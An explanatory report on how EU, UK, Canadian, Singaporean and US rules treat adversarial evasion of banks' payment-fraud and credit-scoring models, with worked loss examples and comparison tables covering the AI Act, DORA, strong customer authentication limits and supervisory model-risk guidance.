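On the recorded data, the model is almost perfectly calibrated. If the bank recovers nothing, the predicted loss on approved payments is 42 × 0.475 × 600, or 11,970 euros, and the actual loss is 12,000 euros. After the night-time fraudsters move to midday, the model blocks only honest customers' payments. The predicted loss rises to 122 × 0.475 × 600, or about 34,800 euros, but the bank loses 60,000 euros. The calibration error rises from 0.001 to 0.42.

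A validator could include those figures in a report without mentioning machine-learning research. The loss has to be calculated from the simulated frauds because the scores understate it by 42% here.

Costs can set the threshold as well. A bank does best to block a payment when the expected cost of approving it exceeds the expected cost of blocking it, which happens when the score is above

cost of a false decline / (cost of a false decline + cost of a missed fraud)

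If a false decline costs 60 euros and a missed fraud costs 600, the threshold is 60/660, or 0.09. Baviskar prints this formula with the cost of a missed fraud in the numerator, which would give 0.91 and let most fraud through. The correct formula still depends on calibrated scores. After the switch, a midday payment with a score of 0.475 has an 82% chance of being fraudulent, so a threshold the bank calculated from recorded data no longer balances the two costs.

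## What European law and other supervisors expect

Unlike the American guidance on model risk, the EU's AI Act is binding law and names model evasion as a threat that some AI systems must withstand. Those systems include models used to decide who gets a loan, but not those used to detect card payment fraud.

### What Article 15 requires

The Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical measures must deal, "where appropriate", with poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples or model evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The list doesn't name extraction or inversion, but both would probably count as attacks on confidentiality.

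The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore a provider. Breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 15 separates two problems that model validation often treats as one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes such as a shift in the data. Out-of-time testing would be reasonable evidence for the fourth paragraph of Article 15, which covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, but not for the fifth.

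How much testing the fifth paragraph requires is much less clear. The measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, and there is no pass mark. It is also uncertain who counts as an attacker. A criminal applying for a loan in a stolen name is plainly an unauthorised outsider, but a genuine applicant who moves debt between accounts for a week to get a better score is using the application form as the bank intended, even though the input is designed to mislead the model.

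Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions, because a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development. A standard that let companies throw out impossible records after the attack, as in FraudBench's filtered test, would make Article 15 easy to satisfy.

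### Why a payment-fraud detector is outside

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", according to the wording the Bank of Finland reproduces.

A payment-fraud detector doesn't really need the exception, because it falls outside the credit category anyway. The toy model, for example, estimates whether a 600-euro transfer is fraudulent, not whether the customer can repay a debt. The exception matters for models that examine loan applications. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a tool that looks for forged identity documents or altered bank statements.

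The Commission published the draft in May. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives 23 June as the end of the consultation, with a final version to follow. The details below could therefore change, but the exception itself is in the Act.

| System | High-risk under the Act and the draft? |
|---|---|
| Payment-fraud detector | No, it doesn't assess creditworthiness |
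| Detector of forged loan documents | No, because of the fraud exception |
| Credit score for a consumer loan | Yes |
| Model that only sets the price of credit | No |
| Money-laundering detector | No, unless it is linked to credit assessment and also meant for that use |
| Public agency's tool for flagging suspect benefit claims | Yes, under a different point |

Fraud detection has to be the system's main purpose. If it is, the system stays outside the high-risk category even when its output later feeds a credit decision. According to the law firm William Fry, a system also doesn't become high-risk just because it uses data from a high-risk one, as long as its own function isn't high-risk. A payment-fraud model could therefore take a customer's credit score as an input without becoming high-risk.

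The boundary between credit scoring and fraud detection is hard to draw for people who borrow in their own name and never intend to repay. The Commission defines creditworthiness as the ability and willingness to meet one's obligations, so a model that identifies these borrowers assesses creditworthiness as well as detecting fraud. A bank avoids Article 15 by describing the model as a fraud detector rather than a credit model.

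### How the opposite claim spreads

On the Commission's reading, assessing creditworthiness is high-risk in general, but pricing, fraud scoring and sorting money-laundering alerts are not. Pricing credit and checking for money laundering can become high-risk when a bank combines them with credit assessment in one system. Companies that sell compliance services sometimes tell banks that fraud detection is high-risk too. Ailoitte's *Credit, fraud, KYC — all high-risk under Annex III* lists all four uses as high-risk whenever they affect a person.

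Part of the confusion may come from the rule on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate people. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk label if they do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. Fraud detectors do profile people, but that alone doesn't make them high-risk, because the rule applies only to systems already on the list.

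The idea that fraud-detection tools are high-risk probably also comes from public benefits, where it is true. The Commission's draft treats a tool that flags suspicious sickness-benefit claims as high-risk, even though a human case handler takes over after the flag, because a flag can delay or stop a payment that someone depends on.

A bank's fraud detector can also cut people off from their money, and the same draft counts payment services among the essential private services. But the credit category protects access to those services only when that access depends on a creditworthiness check. It doesn't protect someone whose card the bank wrongly freezes, or a bank that loses money when fraudsters evade its detector. The Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so its treatment of fraud detectors isn't evidence that lawmakers thought them hard to attack.

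Providers of systems outside the high-risk category, such as payment-fraud models, can follow Article 15 voluntarily. Article 95 encourages codes of conduct that apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to these systems, but the Act does not require payment-fraud models to resist evasion.

### The date has moved

The high-risk rules for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, banks therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 15 for their credit models, although other parts of the Act already apply. After the new date, the rules will cover a model already in service only if its design changes significantly.

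The postponement resulted partly from the missing standards. In June, Clancy (2026) reported the industry's reaction in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. A bank waiting for a standard before choosing a test has gained sixteen months, but the standard may not arrive until most of that time has passed.

### The fraud model that EU payment law audits

An older set of EU rules, the technical standards on strong customer authentication, applies directly to payment-fraud models. Strong customer authentication is the second check, such as a code or fingerprint, that a customer passes when paying online. Since September 2019, the standards have required payment providers in the EU to monitor transactions for fraud, taking account of factors including the amount, stolen login details, signs of malware and known fraud scenarios.

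A provider may skip the second check on a low-risk payment if its overall fraud rate is low enough. For online card payments, the limits are:

| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest permitted fraud rate |
|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% |

The rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type, over a rolling quarter. Suppose a bank handles 100 million euros of online card payments a quarter, and 50,000 euros of them are fraudulent. Its rate is 0.05%, so it can skip the check on low-risk payments up to 250 euros. A gang then learns what the model approves and gets 500 payments of 240 euros through, 120,000 euros in total. The rate rises to 0.17%, above every limit in the table. If it stays there for two quarters in a row, the bank has to stop using the exemption, and many honest customers have to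 enter codes again.

This gives banks a good reason to care about evasion, even without agreement on a standard attacker. But the penalty comes months after the theft, and the fraud rate counts only fraud that someone has noticed. The 250-euro limit is also public, like the cash-reporting limit, although fraudsters can't easily tell which banks qualify.

Providers that use the exemption must have their method, model and reported fraud rates audited every year. An outside auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that. This is the closest of the rules discussed here to compulsory validation of a fraud model. However, the auditor doesn't have to simulate an attacker, and "known fraud scenarios" are only those that criminals have already used.

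### What DORA tests

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires staged attacks. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, payment companies, insurers and most other financial firms. It aims to keep their computer systems working through failures and cyberattacks. It has two levels of testing.

Under DORA's first testing requirement, every firm except the smallest must test all systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA's examples of tests include vulnerability scans, source-code reviews, performance tests and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in.

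A fraud detector will usually be one of the systems tested, since payments are a critical function at any bank. But these tests look for broken or insecure software. When the toy model gives a midday payment a score of 0.475 and approves it, the software is working correctly, so a vulnerability scan would find nothing wrong. The tests could still reveal weaknesses around the model, such as an employee being able to copy the model file or an intruder being able to change the labels in the training data.

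The second level is threat-led penetration testing, which applies to firms that the authorities select for their importance and risk profile, such as the largest banks. At least every three years, testers attack the firm's live systems using the methods of real criminals or hostile states. Specialists first gather intelligence on who is likely to attack the firm and how. The control team, a small group inside the firm that knows about the test, chooses at least three scenarios. The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks. The firm's defenders learn of the test only afterwards, when they review the attack with the testers. The firm must then plan repairs and report the findings to the authority.

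DORA does not rule out a test scenario aimed at the fraud model's decisions. The testers could log in to an account the bank had set up for the purpose, try to send 600 euros to a new payee at night and, if the model blocked the payment, try again at midday. That would be adversarial testing, and if the model approved the second payment, the testers could report this as a weakness for the bank to fix.

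But DORA does not require such a scenario, and testers are unlikely to include one. They usually try to gain control of a system, and those who reach the bank's internal payment system may be able to send money without passing through the customer-facing detector. Their intelligence also comes largely from past cyberattacks rather than from a bank's fraud records.

A scenario with only a few payments wouldn't measure much either. If the testers make three fraudulent payments and the detector blocks all three, that is weak evidence of safety. A detector that approved 37% of such payments would block three in a row a quarter of the time, and one that approved 63% would still do so 5% of the time. A single approval is more useful because it shows that a weakness exists, though not how much money it could cost.

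DORA could help most with models that banks buy from vendors. When a vendor's service supports a critical function, the contract must require the vendor to take part in the bank's threat-led tests. That would make it much harder for the vendor to refuse a long run of artificial queries.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, set out model-risk principles for banks in SS1/23. They took effect on 17 May 2024 and apply to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They don't cover the many smaller and newer banks without this permission, or payment companies that the Authority doesn't supervise.

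In SS1/23, the UK regulator expects firms to consider applying the relevant parts of their model-risk controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. The American guidance leaves out fixed rules. This difference helps with fraud detectors because a validator who followed the UK advice could test the model and the rules together.

SS1/23 is no better at addressing attackers. It expects firms to test models on past observations and plausible scenarios, but the conditions it refers to are economic and market conditions. A bank could meet this expectation for its fraud model by testing it on data from a recession.

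Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It applies from 1 May 2027 to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. The guideline covers models from the reason for building them to their retirement, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. None of its principles addresses an attacker who adapts. E-23 and SS1/23 are supervisory expectations rather than law, although a supervisor can press a bank that ignores them.

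Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for AI in finance. On 7 October 2026 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They therefore cover a fraud model at a small payment company, in proportion to its risk, while the UK principles would not. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that firms are accountable for AI that others develop or run for them, which includes a fraud model bought from a vendor.

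The guidelines' likely effect on evasion is harder to judge. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes the November 2025 proposal that led to the final text. According to the technology site Techgoondu (2025), the proposal named prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a language model, and data poisoning that compromises a generative model's answers. Both threaten chatbots more than models that score payments. A bank could still conclude from its own risk assessment that evasion is the main threat to its fraud model and test for it, but another bank could assess the same kind of model and test only its accuracy.

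### American texts outside model-risk guidance

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the state. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, is binding and requires penetration tests at least once a year, with the same limits as the basic tests under DORA. In October 2024 the department published a letter on AI and cybersecurity that warned about deepfake calls that trick employees, attacks that AI makes faster, theft of the large datasets that AI systems need, and suppliers with weak security. The letter explains how Part 500 applies to these risks but adds no requirements. It covers criminals who use AI or steal data, so it has little bearing on fraudsters who shape payments to get past a bank's model.

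The US Treasury addressed the subject more directly in a March 2024 report on AI-specific cybersecurity risks in finance. The report described evasion, model extraction, data poisoning and data leakage as threats to financial firms' AI systems, the same types of attack that NIST's taxonomy covers. It also discussed fraud detection at length, mainly because large banks have much more fraud data to train on than small ones do. The report imposed no requirements, and the framework for managing AI risks in finance that the Treasury released in February 2026 is also voluntary.

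The US federal banking agencies plan to request information on model risk and AI. The request can't impose a duty on banks, but the answers could be the first broad evidence of whether banks test their fraud models against attackers.

### The texts compared

| Text | Whom it binds, and from when | On evasion of a payment-fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 | Binding duty for credit models; suggestion for fraud models |
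| EU payment authentication standards | Payment providers, from September 2019 | Binding duty to monitor for fraud, with model audits for some; silence on evasion |
| DORA | Most EU financial firms, from 17 January 2025 | Binding duty to test systems; silence on evasion |
| New York, Part 500 | Firms licensed by the state's regulator, in stages up to November 2025 | Binding duty to test security; silence on evasion |
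| UK, SS1/23 | Firms with approved capital models, from 17 May 2024 | Supervisory expectation on model testing; silence on evasion |
| Canada, E-23 | Federally regulated institutions, from 1 May 2027 | Supervisory expectation on model risk; silence on evasion |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | All financial institutions, from 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | Supervisory expectation on AI risks; the bank's own assessment decides |
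| US Treasury's 2024 report | Nobody | Suggestion; evasion named as a threat |

### Are expectations rising?

Supervisors are setting expectations for AI in general. Singapore took less than a year to turn its proposal into final guidelines, and Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that the central bank will consult again in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need. Canada has extended its model-risk guideline to insurers and to AI. Most importantly, the AI Act puts the term "model evasion" into binding law, which none of the older texts on model risk did.

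Most of this has yet to take effect, and regulators have tended to push back the dates. The delay to the AI Act is the clearest case, but Singapore has done something similar. Its proposal gave firms twelve months to prepare. According to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, the final rules on oversight and risk management do start after twelve months, but the controls over a model's life cycle, where testing would naturally belong, start only after twenty-four. ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, had warned of unnecessary burdens and asked the central bank to rely on its existing technology rules instead of creating parallel processes.

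The United States has moved in the other direction, since SR 26-2 dropped the more demanding tests in the 2011 guidance.

There is very little sign of change on fraud models in particular. None of these texts contains a legal reason for a fraud team to simulate an attacker. The strongest pressure to limit evasion probably comes from the EU's fraud-rate limits, which were not written with adversarial testing in mind.

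The AI Act could still have an indirect effect on fraud models. By December 2027 a European bank that is building a new credit model will need people who can attack it, a list of the features an applicant can change, and a way to decide how much resistance is enough. The same people could then test the bank's fraud model. They would need different assumptions about what a card thief can change and how hard each change is, but they would search for the easiest successful change in much the same way.
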